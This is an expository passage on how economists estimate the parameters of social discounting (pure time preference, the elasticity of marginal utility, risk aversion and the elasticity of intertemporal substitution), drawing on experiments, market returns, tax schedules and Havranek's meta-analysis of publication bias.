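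The last difficulty is that people choose between sums of money, whereas δ applies to welfare. If each extra pound adds less welfare than the one before, £133 is worth less than 33% more than £100. With power utility, and assuming that people consider the payment on its own and not as a small addition to their wealth, someone who is indifferent between £100 now and £133 in a year has a δ given by

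1 + δ = 1.33^(1−η)

With η at 0.7, a typical value in experiments with gambles, δ is 9%. Howard estimated the curvature of utility from the students' own choices between lotteries at 0.3 to 0.4, which gave an average discount rate of about 30%. Setting the curvature at 0.7 reduced the rate to 11.6%. Across the whole literature, however, Matousek and colleagues found no systematic difference in discount rates between studies that corrected for curvature and those that did not.

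### Should governments follow private impatience?

Even a perfect measurement of private impatience would not settle whether governments should adopt it. The case for adopting it starts from how cost-benefit analysis treats other preferences. If commuters would pay £5 to save an hour, an analyst counts the hour as worth £5 and does not ask whether they ought to value it more. Economists call this principle consumer sovereignty and base it on the view that people are the best judges of their own well-being. People also have preferences about timing, so an analyst who accepts their valuation of an hour but overrides their impatience seems to respect their preferences only when convenient. Freeman and Groom quote Henderson and Bateman, who made this complaint in 1995 when they warned against "substituting a normative judgment as to how people ought to discount".

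The view that people judge their own welfare best is weakest where time is involved. Someone with present bias makes a plan and then abandons it when the time comes, so respecting that person's preferences means choosing between the earlier and later ones. Mistaken beliefs about lifespan also affect saving. Heimer and colleagues, cited by Freeman and Groom, find that young people tend to underestimate how long they will live and save too little, while older people overestimate it and spend their savings too slowly. A government that copied present bias might likewise approve a project for 2040 and then reject it when 2040 arrived.

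A bigger problem is that consumer sovereignty covers only a person's own affairs. My impatience shows how I compare my own consumption this year with next year's. A carbon tax reduces my consumption to benefit somebody else, and being the best judge of my own welfare gives me no authority over how much theirs should count.

People who are not yet born will also have preferences, but nobody can ask them. Suppose people alive in 2200 are just as impatient as we are. They will prefer a benefit in 2200 to the same benefit in 2201, but will have no reason to prefer one in 2026. So even a government that could follow the private preferences of everyone who will ever live would find no general wish to discount later generations.

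The argument is stronger for a bridge that lasts twenty years, since most of its users are alive today and pay for it themselves. Even then, 33% is the wrong rate. If the bridge returns 10% a year and the government can borrow at 3%, the government can build it and let people pay later. They would get the bridge without giving up anything now, so rejecting it because they are impatient would leave them worse off.

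People also seem to draw on different attitudes when they think about later generations. *Social discounting outpredicts temporal discounting* (2026) found that patience and caring about socially distant people both predicted concern for future generations, but that caring about socially distant people was the stronger predictor. It is therefore doubtful that a test of patience with one's own money can replace a question about future generations.

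### Experiments with choices for other people

A more relevant experiment would ask people to decide for others, as Howard's did. Students went through the same procedure twice, once for payments to themselves and once for anonymous donations to a charity of their choice. Each student had a one in twelve chance of having one decision carried out with real money. The students discounted their own payments at 35–41% a year and the donations at 19–25%.

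Because the same people answered both sets of questions, this is good evidence that discount rates depend on who benefits. Howard also checked whether the students had paid less attention to the questions about donations, and found that their answers to these were no more erratic. The size of the gap is less certain, because it depends on how the students thought of the charity's other income. When Howard estimated this from the data, the rates were 42% for payments to themselves and 32% for donations.

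Donating over three months is still very different from making public policy. Venmans and Groom (2021), in *Social Discounting, Inequality Aversion, and the Environment*, came closer by asking 363 students, most of them at the University of Mons in Belgium, to imagine working for their country's environmental agency. In one task, a sand company wants to close part of a forest to walkers, either now in one region or in twenty years in another. Each student compares closures of different sizes, and the point where their preference switches gives a discount rate. In the version that isolates δ, the two regions have the same amount of forest and neither gains nor loses any in the meantime, so there is no wealth effect.

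The average δ was 0.88%. At that rate, a closure in twenty years has to be about 19% larger than one today to count as equally bad. Venmans and Groom repeated the experiment with 183 other students and got a similar result. δ did not differ noticeably between supporters of different political parties.

The estimate of δ depended on the wording. In one of Venmans and Groom's analyses, δ was 0.37% when the students chose between losses of forest and 1.09% when they chose between gains. The standard model uses a single δ for both. Venmans and Groom also had to discard more than a quarter of the switching points because the answers were inconsistent, which shows how hard people find these choices.

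No money depended on the answers, and the students may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Venmans and Groom argue that hypothetical questions suit public ethics because they remove self-interest. They also defend asking non-experts, drawing on John Rawls's view that we should test moral principles against our considered judgements about particular cases and adjust one or the other until they agree. If a whole society should do the same, a discount rate that experts favour but the public could not endorse needs further examination.

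A later experiment makes the figure of 0.88% look much less secure. Disque, Drupp and Groom (2026), in *An experimental test of dual discounting for consumption and the environment*, built on the same method, asked 441 students in Hamburg, Bremen and Exeter to choose between public projects, and estimated δ at 3.84%. At that rate, welfare a century from now counts about 2% as much as welfare today, compared with about 41% at 0.88%.

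The new experiment covered private consumption as well as forests and air quality, but that does not explain the difference, because δ was less than 0.2 points lower for the environment than for consumption. Disque and colleagues also found that people's answers depended on whether they expected growth or decline, and rejected central assumptions of the usual utility function. If the model does not describe how people choose, the δ it produces may partly reflect the poor fit.

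Freeman and Groom call a δ of around 4% extremely high compared with expert opinion. They treat the socially framed studies as evidence that people are more patient on society's behalf than on their own, not as a direct estimate of δ. That reading is reasonable, but they also say the rates in this literature are often close to 1% or below and cite Howard as an example, although Howard's rates for donations are about twenty times that. The finding that people discount less when they choose for others is therefore better supported than any particular value of δ.

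### Inferring δ from market returns

Economists who want evidence from real decisions usually turn to financial markets. They take r from observed returns and rearrange the Ramsey rule, as Nordhaus did to reach his 3%:

δ = r − ηg

Market returns have an advantage over experiments, since they reflect large sums and long commitments, and investors have strong reasons to choose carefully.

Markets offer many returns, which makes it difficult to choose one. For example, Barrage and Nordhaus's DICE-2023 model, as Freeman and Groom describe it, assumes a safe return of 2% and an extra 5% for bearing the average risk of the market. Cutting emissions pays off more when the economy does well, but the link is weaker than for ordinary investments, so it carries about half the market's risk. The required return on climate investment is therefore 2% + 0.5 × 5%, or 4.5%.

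With growth at 2% a year, these returns imply very different values of δ:

| Return used for r | δ if η = 1 | δ if η = 1.5 | δ if η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (safe) | 0% | −1% | −2% |
| 4.5% (climate investment) | 2.5% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 7% (whole market) | 5% | 4% | 3% |

A negative δ would mean that later welfare counts for more than present welfare, which hardly anyone believes. Using the market return instead of the safe return raises δ by five percentage points, although people's patience is the same in both rows. An analyst who uses a risky return without separately adjusting for risk will therefore mistake a dislike of risk for impatience.

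The DICE-2023 values, δ = 1% and η = 1.5, are hard to interpret without a growth forecast. They fit a safe return of 2% only if consumption grows by about 0.7% a year. With 2% growth, they imply a safe return of 4%, and lowering that to 2% would require a lower δ, a lower η or both. The adjustment for uncertain growth is far too small to close the gap.

Richer models can separate attitudes to risk from attitudes to time. Freeman and Groom describe one by Emmerling and colleagues, who set the EIS at 2/3 and chose a much stronger aversion to risk, about 7.3, to match the extra return that investors demand for bearing risk. They then set δ at 1.546% so that the model produced a safe return of 1%. The three decimal places come from this fitting and don't show how precisely δ is known. Because δ is chosen to make the model fit after the other terms are set, it also absorbs any errors in how the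 model treats growth, taxes or risk.

Freeman and Groom conclude that market returns are a useful check on an ethical choice of δ but cannot replace it. If a government's parameters imply a safe return far from the one in the market, the government should be able to explain why.

### Saving and other people's descendants

One possible explanation is that private saving understates how much people care about the future. The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1967 that people may be unwilling to save more on their own but willing to vote for a law that makes everyone save more, a result that became known as the isolation paradox.

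Suppose, for example, that £1 saved today gives the saver's heirs £2. A man values £1 for his own heirs at 45p in his own pocket, so saving £1 is worth only 90p to him and he does not do it. He also values £1 for a stranger at 30p and £1 for a stranger's heirs at 20p. If a stranger saves £1, he counts a loss of 30p and a gain of 40p, so he is glad when other people save. Under a law that makes him and 100 strangers each save £1, he loses 10p from his own saving and gains £10 from theirs.

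The result depends on the man giving a stranger's heirs two thirds of the weight he gives the stranger, but his own heirs only 45% of the weight he gives himself. If both proportions were 45%, the law would not appeal to him. The difference is plausible because his own comfort is at stake only when he weighs his heirs against himself.

Frikk Nesje developed a related objection in 2024 to inferring δ from saving. Parents who save for their children also benefit other people who care about the next generation as a whole. The parents have no reason to take that benefit into account, so each family saves less than all of them together would want. Lower saving means less capital and a higher return on it. An economist who infers δ from that return will conclude that people care less about the future than they actually do.

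Freeman and Groom report a numerical illustration by Nesje in which the efficient discount rate falls by about 20–40% when concern for the next generation across families is only 10–20% stronger than the altruism inferred from saving. Cutting Nordhaus's initial 5% rate by that much gives 3–4% and makes the present value of a benefit a century away 2.6 to 6.8 times as large. The exact figures depend on the model, and saving data cannot show how much people care about other families' descendants.

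## Four meanings of the elasticity of marginal utility

η is easier to measure than δ, because many ordinary choices depend on how much less an extra pound is worth to someone who already has more. But the choices differ in kind, and a person's attitude in one of them need not match their attitude in another.

### Four choices and one parameter

In the standard model, an extra pound is worth 2^η times as much at an income of £20,000 as at £40,000. Economists use this ratio to answer four different questions.

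In one meaning, η measures only how quickly the satisfaction from extra money falls as income rises. For example, a woman can earn £100 by doing tedious work, every hour of which is equally unpleasant. Her choice involves no delay, no risk and no one else. If η is 1, she will work at most half as many hours for the £100 on an income of £40,000 as she would on £20,000. If η is 2, she will work at most a quarter as many.

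Now suppose she is certain to have £20,000 this year and £40,000 next year. The EIS, or 1/η, measures how willing she is to move consumption between the two years. With δ at zero, she would give up as much as £2 next year for an extra £1 today if η is 1, and as much as £4 if η is 2.

Letting a coin toss decide which of the two incomes she gets isolates risk. The certain income she would accept instead measures her aversion to it. Giving the two incomes to two strangers isolates inequality. An official can take money from the richer stranger and pass it to the poorer, but some of it is lost on the way. The economist Arthur Okun compared this to carrying water in a leaky bucket. The largest leak the official would tolerate measures aversion to inequality.

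| η | Weight on £1 for a person with half the income | Largest acceptable leak | Certain income as good as the coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | £28,300 |
| 1.25 | 2.4 | 58% | £27,900 |
| 1.5 | 2.8 | 65% | £27,500 |
| 2 | 4 | 75% | £26,700 |
| 3 | 8 | 88% | £25,300 |

A person's answers need not all fall in one row. A cautious investor, for example, may care little about other people's poverty. Freeman and Groom describe the equality of these parameters as "an imposed structure rather than an empirical fact".

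Even the elasticities for satisfaction and inequality can differ. The standard model adds up everyone's utility, so it favours the poor only because an extra pound does more for them. A planner may also think that a gain in welfare matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off, a view that philosophers call prioritarianism. If the satisfaction from an extra pound falls with income at an elasticity of 1.25 and this extra priority adds 0.5, the planner's total elasticity is 1.75, and the relative weight on an extra pound for a person with half the income rises from 2.4 to 3.4.

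Climate economists often use evidence about one meaning of η to choose its value for another. In *Towards a representative social cost of carbon*, Dong, Tol and Wang (2024) converted survey answers about risk-taking from 76 countries into values of η for discounting. They acknowledged that this sidestepped the question of whether attitudes to risk, time and inequality are the same.

### Letting risk and timing differ

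In 1989 Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin published a model that gives risk and timing a parameter each. Leaving population aside, the version that *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks* (2015) applies to climate policy is

Uₜ = { (1 − β) cₜ^(1−1/ψ) + β [E(Uₜ₊₁^(1−γ))]^((1−1/ψ)/(1−γ)) }^(1/(1−1/ψ))

Here ψ (psi) is the EIS, γ (gamma) is relative risk aversion, E is an average over everything that might happen, and β is the yearly discount factor on welfare, exp(−δ). The formula is easiest to read from the inside out:

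1. Take every level of welfare that might lie ahead from next year onwards, and find the single certain level that would be just as good. The higher γ is, the further this lies below the average.
2. Combine that certain level with this year's consumption. The lower ψ is, the less plenty in one period makes up for scarcity in the other.
3. Use the outer exponent to turn the result back into units of consumption.

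Economists call such preferences recursive because next year's welfare includes the welfare of the year after, and so on. *The Endogenous Grid Method for Epstein-Zin Preferences* (2026) notes that if γ equals 1/ψ, the exponent on the square bracket becomes 1 and the model reduces to the standard one.

The effect on the discount rate is clearest when growth varies independently from year to year, with a normal distribution. The rate for a safe benefit is then

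r = δ + g/ψ − ½γ(1 + 1/ψ)σ²

The wealth effect now depends only on the EIS, and risk aversion appears only in the last term, which is the planner's precaution against bad years. Setting both γ and 1/ψ equal to η gives the standard model's correction for uncertain growth, ½η(η + 1)σ².

The calibration by Emmerling and colleagues (2025) uses an EIS of 2/3, a γ of 7.313 and a δ of 1.546%. Someone with a γ of 7.3 would accept £22,300 for certain in place of the coin toss. The table shows what the formula gives for the calibrated values, with growth of 2% and a standard deviation of 2%, alongside the results of two versions of the standard model that use the same δ.

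| | 1/EIS | Risk aversion | Safe discount rate | £1 million in a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model, η = 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5% | £12,300 |
| Epstein–Zin | 1.5 | 7.313 | 4.2% | £16,300 |
| Standard model, η = 7.313 | 7.313 | 7.313 | 15% | 85p |

An analyst who uses a single parameter to represent a strong dislike of risk has to accept the result in the last row. Gollier, in *Term Structures of Discount Rates*, describes the problem with a moderate η. The standard model then produces safe rates that are too high and risk premiums that are too small, and a government that followed it would crowd private investors out of the riskiest projects.

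The simple formula gives 4.2%, far above the 1% that Emmerling and colleagues were aiming for. With growth at 2%, reaching 1% would require a standard deviation of growth of about 6.2%, three times the figure in the example. Their result therefore depends on risks that are larger or more persistent than ordinary year-to-year variation in growth, or on much slower growth. In the Epstein–Zin model, strong risk aversion has little effect on the discount rate unless the risk is large.

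For a project whose benefits rise and fall in step with consumption, the planner adds a risk premium of γσ² to the safe rate. Risk aversion then changes the discount rate by ½γ(1 − 1/ψ)σ² in total. The direction of this effect depends on the EIS, since more risk aversion lowers the rate when the EIS is 2/3 but raises it when the EIS is above 1. Hogan and Wagner (2020), in *Carbon Prices, Preferences, and the Timing of Uncertainty*, put Epstein–Zin preferences into the DICE model and likewise found that the EIS mattered more than risk aversion. They concluded that these preferences do not avoid the old ethical argument about discounting.

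The result would probably change in a model with a real chance of disaster. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) explains that if emissions make very low consumption possible, a high γ raises the cost of carbon, because cutting emissions works as insurance. A planner may then want a high EIS for comparing distant dates and a separate, high γ for pricing unlikely catastrophes.

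A drawback of the extra parameter is that it makes preferences depend on when uncertainty is resolved. Suppose a coin toss will settle a country's income in 2100, and nobody can act on the result beforehand. A government with standard preferences does not mind whether it learns the result now or in 2099. With Epstein–Zin preferences and γ above 1/ψ, it would pay to know now. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026), in *Time Consistency Temporal Resolution and Separation*, recall that Epstein and Zin warned that attitudes to timing seem "intertwined" with risk aversion and the EIS. Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki call the separation of risk aversion from the EIS only partial.

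A second oddity arises in the choice between two bets. In the first, a coin toss gives either a large prize today or a small prize in a year. In the second, it gives either a small prize today or a large prize in a year. The first bet should appeal to an impatient person because it attaches the large prize to the early date, but it has one very good and one very poor outcome, while the second has two middling ones. Even an impatient person will therefore choose the second if they dislike risk enough. Dillenberger, Gottlieb and Ortoleva (2025) call a preference for the first bet stochastic impatience, and show that a large enough gap between risk aversion and 1/EIS violates it. According to an earlier version of their work, *Separation of Time and Risk Preferences* (2020), Epstein–Zin preferences violate it at all commonly used parameter values.

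### Evidence from happiness and taxes

The most direct evidence on satisfaction comes from surveys that ask people how happy they are. In *The marginal utility of income* (2008), Richard Layard and colleagues used six such surveys, with data from more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005. They assumed that a one-point rise in the happiness score represents the same gain in utility anywhere on the scale, and estimated the η that best fitted people's scores to their incomes. The six estimates ranged from 1.19 to 1.34, with a combined value of 1.26. At that value, each doubling of income adds about a sixth less satisfaction than the previous doubling.

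The estimate is too high if a point near the top of the happiness scale stands for a larger gain than a point near the bottom. Layard and colleagues found some sign of this, but correcting for it lowered the combined estimate only to 1.24. The agreement between six surveys is reassuring, but all six share the same weaknesses, since people may use the scale differently, get used to a higher income, or be happy because of other things that correlate with income. For Britain alone the estimate was 1.32, with a confidence interval that includes 1.

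Income taxes offer evidence from collective decisions. Suppose a parliament sets taxes so that everyone gives up the same amount of utility. If y is income and T(y) is the tax on it, then

U(y) − U(y − T(y)) = the same amount for everyone

With power utility, comparing people on slightly different incomes gives

η = ln(1 − marginal tax rate) / ln(1 − average tax rate)

If a person pays 20% of their income in tax, and 30% on the last pound, the implied η is ln(0.7)/ln(0.8), or about 1.6. Under a flat tax the two rates are equal, so η is 1.

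Groom and Maddison (2018), in *New Estimates of the Elasticity of Marginal Utility for the UK*, obtained 1.515 from the contemporary British tax schedule and about 1.57 from the schedules of 1949 to 2010. An advantage of these estimates is that they rest on choices that governments made and kept to over decades. Their weakness is the assumption that taxes are set so that everyone sacrifices the same amount of utility. Parliaments also consider revenue, work incentives and votes, and if they mean to take more utility from the rich than from the poor, the formula overestimates how fast marginal utility falls as income rises.

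### Evidence on inequality

The η implied by choices about redistribution depends heavily on whether the poor live at home or abroad. Freeman and Groom cite a survey by Del Campo and colleagues in which estimates from taxes and incomes within a country mostly lie between 1 and 2, while estimates from foreign aid are roughly 0.4 to 0.7. At an η of 1.5, a pound for someone with a tenth of one's income counts 32 times as much as a pound for oneself, compared with about three times as much at an η of 0.5.

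Donor governments probably give foreigners less weight, and the method counts this as a low aversion to inequality. The alternative, that an extra pound does so much less for a poor person because of a border, is hard to believe. Estimates from people's choices about future generations could have the same problem. If people care less about remote descendants, a method based only on how rich those descendants are will get η wrong.

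Laboratory experiments on fairness are harder to use. Many estimate a model by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt in which people dislike being behind others and, usually less strongly, being ahead of them. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, pooled 289 estimates from 40 articles and found an average dislike of 0.467 for each pound a person is behind and 0.331 for each pound ahead. At 0.331, a person who is ahead will give up £1 only if the poorer partner receives more than about £2. The experiments show that people will pay to reduce inequality, but their numbers are not values of η, because they measure how people feel about a gap between themselves and somebody else, whereas a planner compares two strangers. The dislike also depends on the gap in pounds, not on the ratio of the two incomes.

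### Evidence on risk

Estimates from studies of risk vary most. In Freeman and Groom's review, laboratory choices between lotteries with real payouts give a relative risk aversion of about 0.3 to 0.5, and a field experiment with a representative sample of Danes gives 0.74. Evidence on how much people work suggests about 1 and is hard to reconcile with anything above 2. Older Americans' responses to hypothetical gambles over lifetime income imply about 4, and some studies of how much people pay to lower the excess on their car insurance imply more than 10. Part of that last figure reflects insurance buyers' tendency to misjudge small probabilities rather than their utility. Groom and Maddison's estimate from British insurance data is 2.19.

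Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2022), in *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think*, pooled 1,021 estimates of risk aversion from 92 studies that used data on consumption and asset returns. They included only studies that separate risk aversion from the EIS, mostly with Epstein–Zin preferences. The estimates vary greatly, with a mean of 7.5 and a median of 1.3 in economics journals, and a mean of 45 and a median of 18 in finance journals.

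Selective reporting explains much of this. An imprecise study needs a large estimate to reach statistical significance, so researchers may search for one, or leave the study unpublished if they do not find it. After correcting for this bias, Elminejad and colleagues put mean risk aversion at 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance, depending on the correction method. They found that the bias had inflated the mean about sevenfold. They also collected 446 values that modellers had assumed, and the most common was 10. The journal version, *Relative Risk Aversion* (2025), still reports that assumed values are systematically larger than estimates.

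The two fields' estimates still differ widely after correction. Finance studies are mostly about why shares have paid so much more than safe assets. If investors also feared rare disasters that the model leaves out, the estimate of γ reflects that fear too.

### Pooling the roles

Groom and Maddison combined their British estimates from taxes, saving, consumer demand and insurance with the one from life satisfaction. The pooled value was 1.53, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.44 to 1.61, and a pooling method that allows the true values to differ gave 1.59. They could not reject the hypothesis that all the methods measure the same number. This only weakly supports a single η, because a test on so few estimates can easily miss a real difference, and the estimates range from 1.32 to 2.19.

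Acland and Greenberg's much larger meta-analysis, which Freeman and Groom also cite, has a central value of 1.6 and a recommended range of 1.2 to 2.0. Most of its studies infer η from how households spread their consumption over time, so it adds little independent evidence about inequality or satisfaction.

The table shows what each estimate would mean if a planner used it as η, with δ at zero and growth at 2%.

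| Evidence | Estimate | Weight on £1 at half the income | £1 million in a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign aid | 0.4–0.7 | 1.3–1.6 | £250,000–£460,000 |
| Risk, economics journals (Elminejad and colleagues) | 1 | 2 | £138,000 |
| Life satisfaction (Layard and colleagues) | 1.26 | 2.4 | £83,000 |
| British income tax (Groom and Maddison) | 1.5 | 2.9 | £51,000 |
| Mixed methods (Acland and Greenberg) | 1.6 | 3.0 | £43,000 |
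| British insurance (Groom and Maddison) | 2.19 | 4.6 | £14,000 |
| Risk, finance journals (Elminejad and colleagues) | 2–7 | 4–128 | £2–£20,000 |

### Which role a long-horizon rate needs

The people who pay for a sea wall today will be dead when most of its benefits arrive, and those who benefit will probably be richer. The wealth effect in a social discount rate is therefore a comparison between people. It should reflect how much less an extra pound benefits a richer person, and any special priority given to the worse off. The most relevant evidence, from life satisfaction and domestic redistribution, suggests an elasticity between 1.2 and 1.6. Hammitt (2026) points out that every method of estimating the marginal utility of income rests on strong assumptions, and suggests that choosing the weights has to be a matter of judgement. The British reviewers made such a judgement in choosing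 1.25.

Risk aversion also matters, because incomes in 2200 are uncertain. It belongs in the adjustment for uncertain growth, where it lowers the risk-free discount rate. If it were also used to set the wealth effect, aversion to the risk of a poor future would reduce the value placed on benefits in a rich one.

The best argument for a single value goes back to the economist John Harsanyi. If you judged a society without knowing which of its members you would be, with an equal chance of being any of them, inequality between people would be a risk to you, so you should treat inequality and risk alike. A critic could reply that a gambler accepts the chance of losing for the sake of a possible gain, whereas someone certain to be poor gains nothing from another person's wealth. A single value also avoids the odd preferences about early information and paired bets, and gives analysts fewer parameters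 to adjust until they get the answer they want. For practical reasons, Freeman and Groom recommend one value for comparisons across people and across time, which they call a public convention.

Using a single value of η also links judgements that many people would want to keep separate. Someone who cares a great deal about poverty today will choose a high η, and in a growing economy must then give less weight to benefits for later, richer generations. The lower weight follows if all that matters is who is poorer, but not if the person favours redistribution because citizens owe each other special support.

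Observed behaviour supports separate values for risk aversion and the EIS. In *The Cross-Section of Household Preferences*, Calvet, Campbell and colleagues (2021) estimated Epstein–Zin preferences from the wealth and investments of Swedish households. They found a median risk aversion of 7.5 and a median EIS of 0.7, close to Emmerling and colleagues' calibration. In the standard model, a risk aversion of 7.5 would mean an EIS of 0.13, and the most cautious households would be the least willing to shift consumption over time. Risk aversion and the EIS were almost unrelated among the Swedish households, and unrelated among the older Americans who answered questions about lifetime income.

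This shows that the standard model describes households badly, which matters most to those who base discounting on behaviour. Kelleher and Wagner (2018) note in *Prescriptivism, Risk Aversion, and Intertemporal Substitution in Climate Economics* that the separation came from financial economics, where it was used to match real behaviour, and that it sometimes brings descriptive discount rates down close to prescriptive ones. A planner who rejects market evidence on δ cannot simply take a γ of 7 from the same markets, and needs an ethical reason to be that cautious on behalf of others.

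For an ordinary project, it makes little difference whether one uses a single η or separate values for risk aversion and intertemporal substitution, provided that η comes from evidence about distribution. In the earlier example, raising risk aversion from 1.5 to 7.3 lowered the safe rate by 0.3 percentage points. Separate values are worth the added complexity when a policy's main benefit is to prevent a catastrophe. In either case, the Epstein–Zin formula multiplies growth by 1/ψ, not γ. Anyone who bases the wealth effect on how people behave therefore needs estimates of the EIS, and evidence on risk aversion from insurance or share prices cannot replace them.

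## What the meta-analyses find about shifting consumption over time

Economists have estimated the EIS since the early 1980s, mostly by one method. An economist collects figures on consumption growth and the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus inflation, for many quarters or many households, and fits the Euler equation to them as a straight line:

consumption growth = α + ψ × expected real interest rate + error

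The slope ψ is the EIS, or 1/η in the standard model. Impatience, δ, is part of the constant α, so economists can estimate the slope without knowing δ.

### Why the slope is hard to measure

Interest rates do not move at random. Central banks usually raise them in a boom, when consumption is behaving unusually for other reasons, and a line fitted to the raw figures mixes the two effects. Economists also tend to have data on the inflation that occurred, not the inflation people expected. The usual remedy for both problems is an instrument, a variable such as last year's inflation that people already know and that helps to predict the real interest rate. With one instrument z, the estimate is

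ψ = cov(z, consumption growth) / cov(z, real interest rate)

where cov is the covariance, a measure of how two quantities move together. If z hardly predicts the interest rate, the denominator is close to zero, and a small accident in the numerator can produce a huge estimate of either sign. Economists call such an instrument weak. *Optimal Linear Instrumental Variables Approximations* (2018) recounts that Motohiro Yogo applied the method to a number of countries in 2004 and argued that most of them had this problem. Quarterly American data have stronger instruments, and there the 2018 paper found no clear sign that a regression without instruments goes wrong.

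An economist can also put the interest rate on the left of the equation and estimate 1/ψ directly. *Overidentification testing with weak instruments and heteroskedasticity* (2025) sets out both versions. Without instruments, they can give very different estimates, because the product of the two slopes is R², the share of the variation that the line explains. If interest rates explain 4% of the variation in consumption growth and the first slope is 0.2, the reverse slope is also 0.2. The first regression then implies an η of 5 and the second an η of 0.2. Good instruments remove this contradiction, but weak ones do not. Yogo showed that weak instruments could explain an old puzzle, in which economists found an EIS well below 1 but could not distinguish its inverse from 1 when they estimated it directly.

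The Euler equation also assumes that people can borrow and save freely. A family that spends its wages as they arrive and cannot get a loan will not react to interest rates, even if it is willing to shift its spending. If such families account for half of all consumption and the other half has an EIS of 0.6, national data will show a slope of about 0.3. *Robust Comparative Statics for the Elasticity of Intertemporal Substitution* (Flynn, Schmidt and Toda, 2022) points out that the measured slope need not equal the preference parameter when people face borrowing limits. This matters for discounting because η should describe people's preferences, not their access to credit. Household surveys let economists study asset owners separately, but most studies use national totals.

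### Havranek's 2,735 estimates

Modellers have found support in this literature for almost any value of the EIS. One published model cites a study by Annette Vissing-Jorgensen to support an EIS of 0.5, and another cites the same study to support one well over 1. Tomas Havranek listed these and ten other examples, ranging from 0.2 to 2, in a 2013 working paper, *Publication Bias in Measuring Intertemporal Substitution*. He published the final version in 2015 as *Measuring Intertemporal Substitution*.

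Havranek collected 2,735 estimates of the elasticity from 169 published studies. Excluding a few extreme values, their mean was 0.5. It rose to 0.7 when he used only each study's median estimate, to 0.8 for studies of household data, and to 0.9 for studies in the five leading economics journals. These averages seem to support an η only slightly above 1.

Havranek argued that selective reporting had inflated estimates of the EIS, much as it inflates estimates of private impatience and risk aversion. A negative EIS would mean that people prefer uneven consumption over time to steady consumption, so researchers tend to discard negative estimates but keep those that are too large by chance. They may also search for a statistically significant result, which requires an estimate about twice its standard error, the typical size of the chance error.

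Both habits make imprecise studies report larger values. A funnel plot, which graphs each estimate against its precision, can show this. Without selective reporting, the precise estimates cluster at the top and the imprecise ones spread evenly on both sides below them. In Havranek's plot, the negative side is much emptier than the positive side, and the most precise estimates are positive but small.

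To measure the distortion, he fitted the line

reported EIS = EIS₀ + β × standard error

Here EIS₀ is the estimate we would expect from a study with no chance error, and β is zero if there is no selective reporting. If the true EIS were zero and every researcher reported an estimate just large enough to be statistically significant, β would be about 2.

| Estimates | Uncorrected mean | β | Corrected mean (EIS₀) |
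|---|---|---|---|
| All, compared within each study | 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.01 |
| All, with sample size used to predict the standard error | 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.03 |
| Median estimate from each study | 0.7 | 2.7 | 0.03 |
| Household data only | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.17 |
| Five leading journals only | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.17 |

Selective reporting therefore accounts for the entire overall mean of about 0.5. About 80% of the published estimates were positive. If the true average is zero, there should be as many negative estimates as positive ones, which implies that about 1,640 negative estimates are missing and that researchers reported only a quarter of the negative results they obtained.

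The corrected mean was zero for national data and 0.3–0.4 for households that own assets. Havranek considered the asset-holder range best for modellers, since the Euler equation need not hold for people outside asset markets. The highest upper limit he found for asset holders was 0.8, and he concluded that larger values conflict with most of the evidence. In the standard model, an EIS of 0.8 corresponds to an η of 1.25, so on his reading household behaviour does not support an η of 1.

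### Differences between countries

Havranek, Roman Horvath, Zuzana Irsova and Marek Rusnak used the same collection to study why estimates differ between countries. *Cross-Country Heterogeneity in Intertemporal Substitution* (2013, published in a journal in 2015) covers 104 countries and controls for about 30 features of study design. Income and share ownership best explained the remaining differences, with people shifting consumption more in rich countries and in countries where more households own shares. Studies of individual households also found lower elasticities for the poor and for people without assets.

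The data behind the country comparisons are uneven. More than half of the estimates are for the United States, while France has 44 and Germany 39. Havranek's own correction also reduces the average of 0.5 to almost zero, yet modellers still use 0.5. The textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) cites the cross-country study to support 0.5 as a plausible international average.

Poor households may shift consumption less simply because they cannot borrow. In that case their low EIS gives no information about η. Or they may spend most of their income on food and rent, which nobody can easily postpone, and then η really does fall as people get richer. Suppose that everyone needs £10,000 a year for necessities and gets logarithmic utility from the rest. For someone who consumes c, the elasticity is

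η = c / (c − 10,000)

η is 2 at £20,000, 1.33 at £40,000 and 1.05 at £200,000. An extra pound is therefore worth 1/19 as much to a person on £200,000 as to a person on £20,000. With a constant η of 2, it would be worth 1/100 as much. At 2% growth, consumption rises tenfold in about 116 years. An analyst who measured η among today's poor and kept it constant would undervalue a benefit at that date by a factor of about five.

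### Turning an EIS into η

The table converts several of these figures into η, then into a discount rate with δ at zero and growth at 2%.

| EIS | η | Discount rate | £1 million in a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (upper limit for asset holders) | 1.25 | 2.5% | £84,600 |
| 0.5 (uncorrected mean) | 2 | 4% | £19,800 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 5% | £7,600 |
| 0.35 (middle of the range for asset holders) | 2.9 | 5.7% | £3,900 |
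| 0.3 | 3.3 | 6.7% | £1,600 |
| 0.17 (all household data, corrected) | 5.9 | 11.8% | £15 |
| 0 (national data, corrected) | no finite value | – | – |

Because η is the inverse of the EIS, an error in the EIS changes η most when the EIS is low, as it is in most of the corrected estimates. Lowering the EIS from 0.8 to 0.7 raises η by less than 0.2, but lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1 raises η from 5 to 10. For household data as a whole, the 95% confidence interval for the EIS runs from about 0.07 to 0.28, which implies an η of roughly 3.5 to 15.

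A household with an EIS of zero wants exactly the same consumption every year, whatever the interest rate. A planner with this attitude would refuse to give up a pound today for any benefit, however large, to a richer generation. Havranek's estimate for the full sample was 0.0145, with an interval from just below zero to about 0.03. Because the interval includes zero, the corresponding values of η, the inverse of the EIS, are everything above 31 and everything below about −360. Inverting the estimate alone gives 69, which is misleading because it hides this range.

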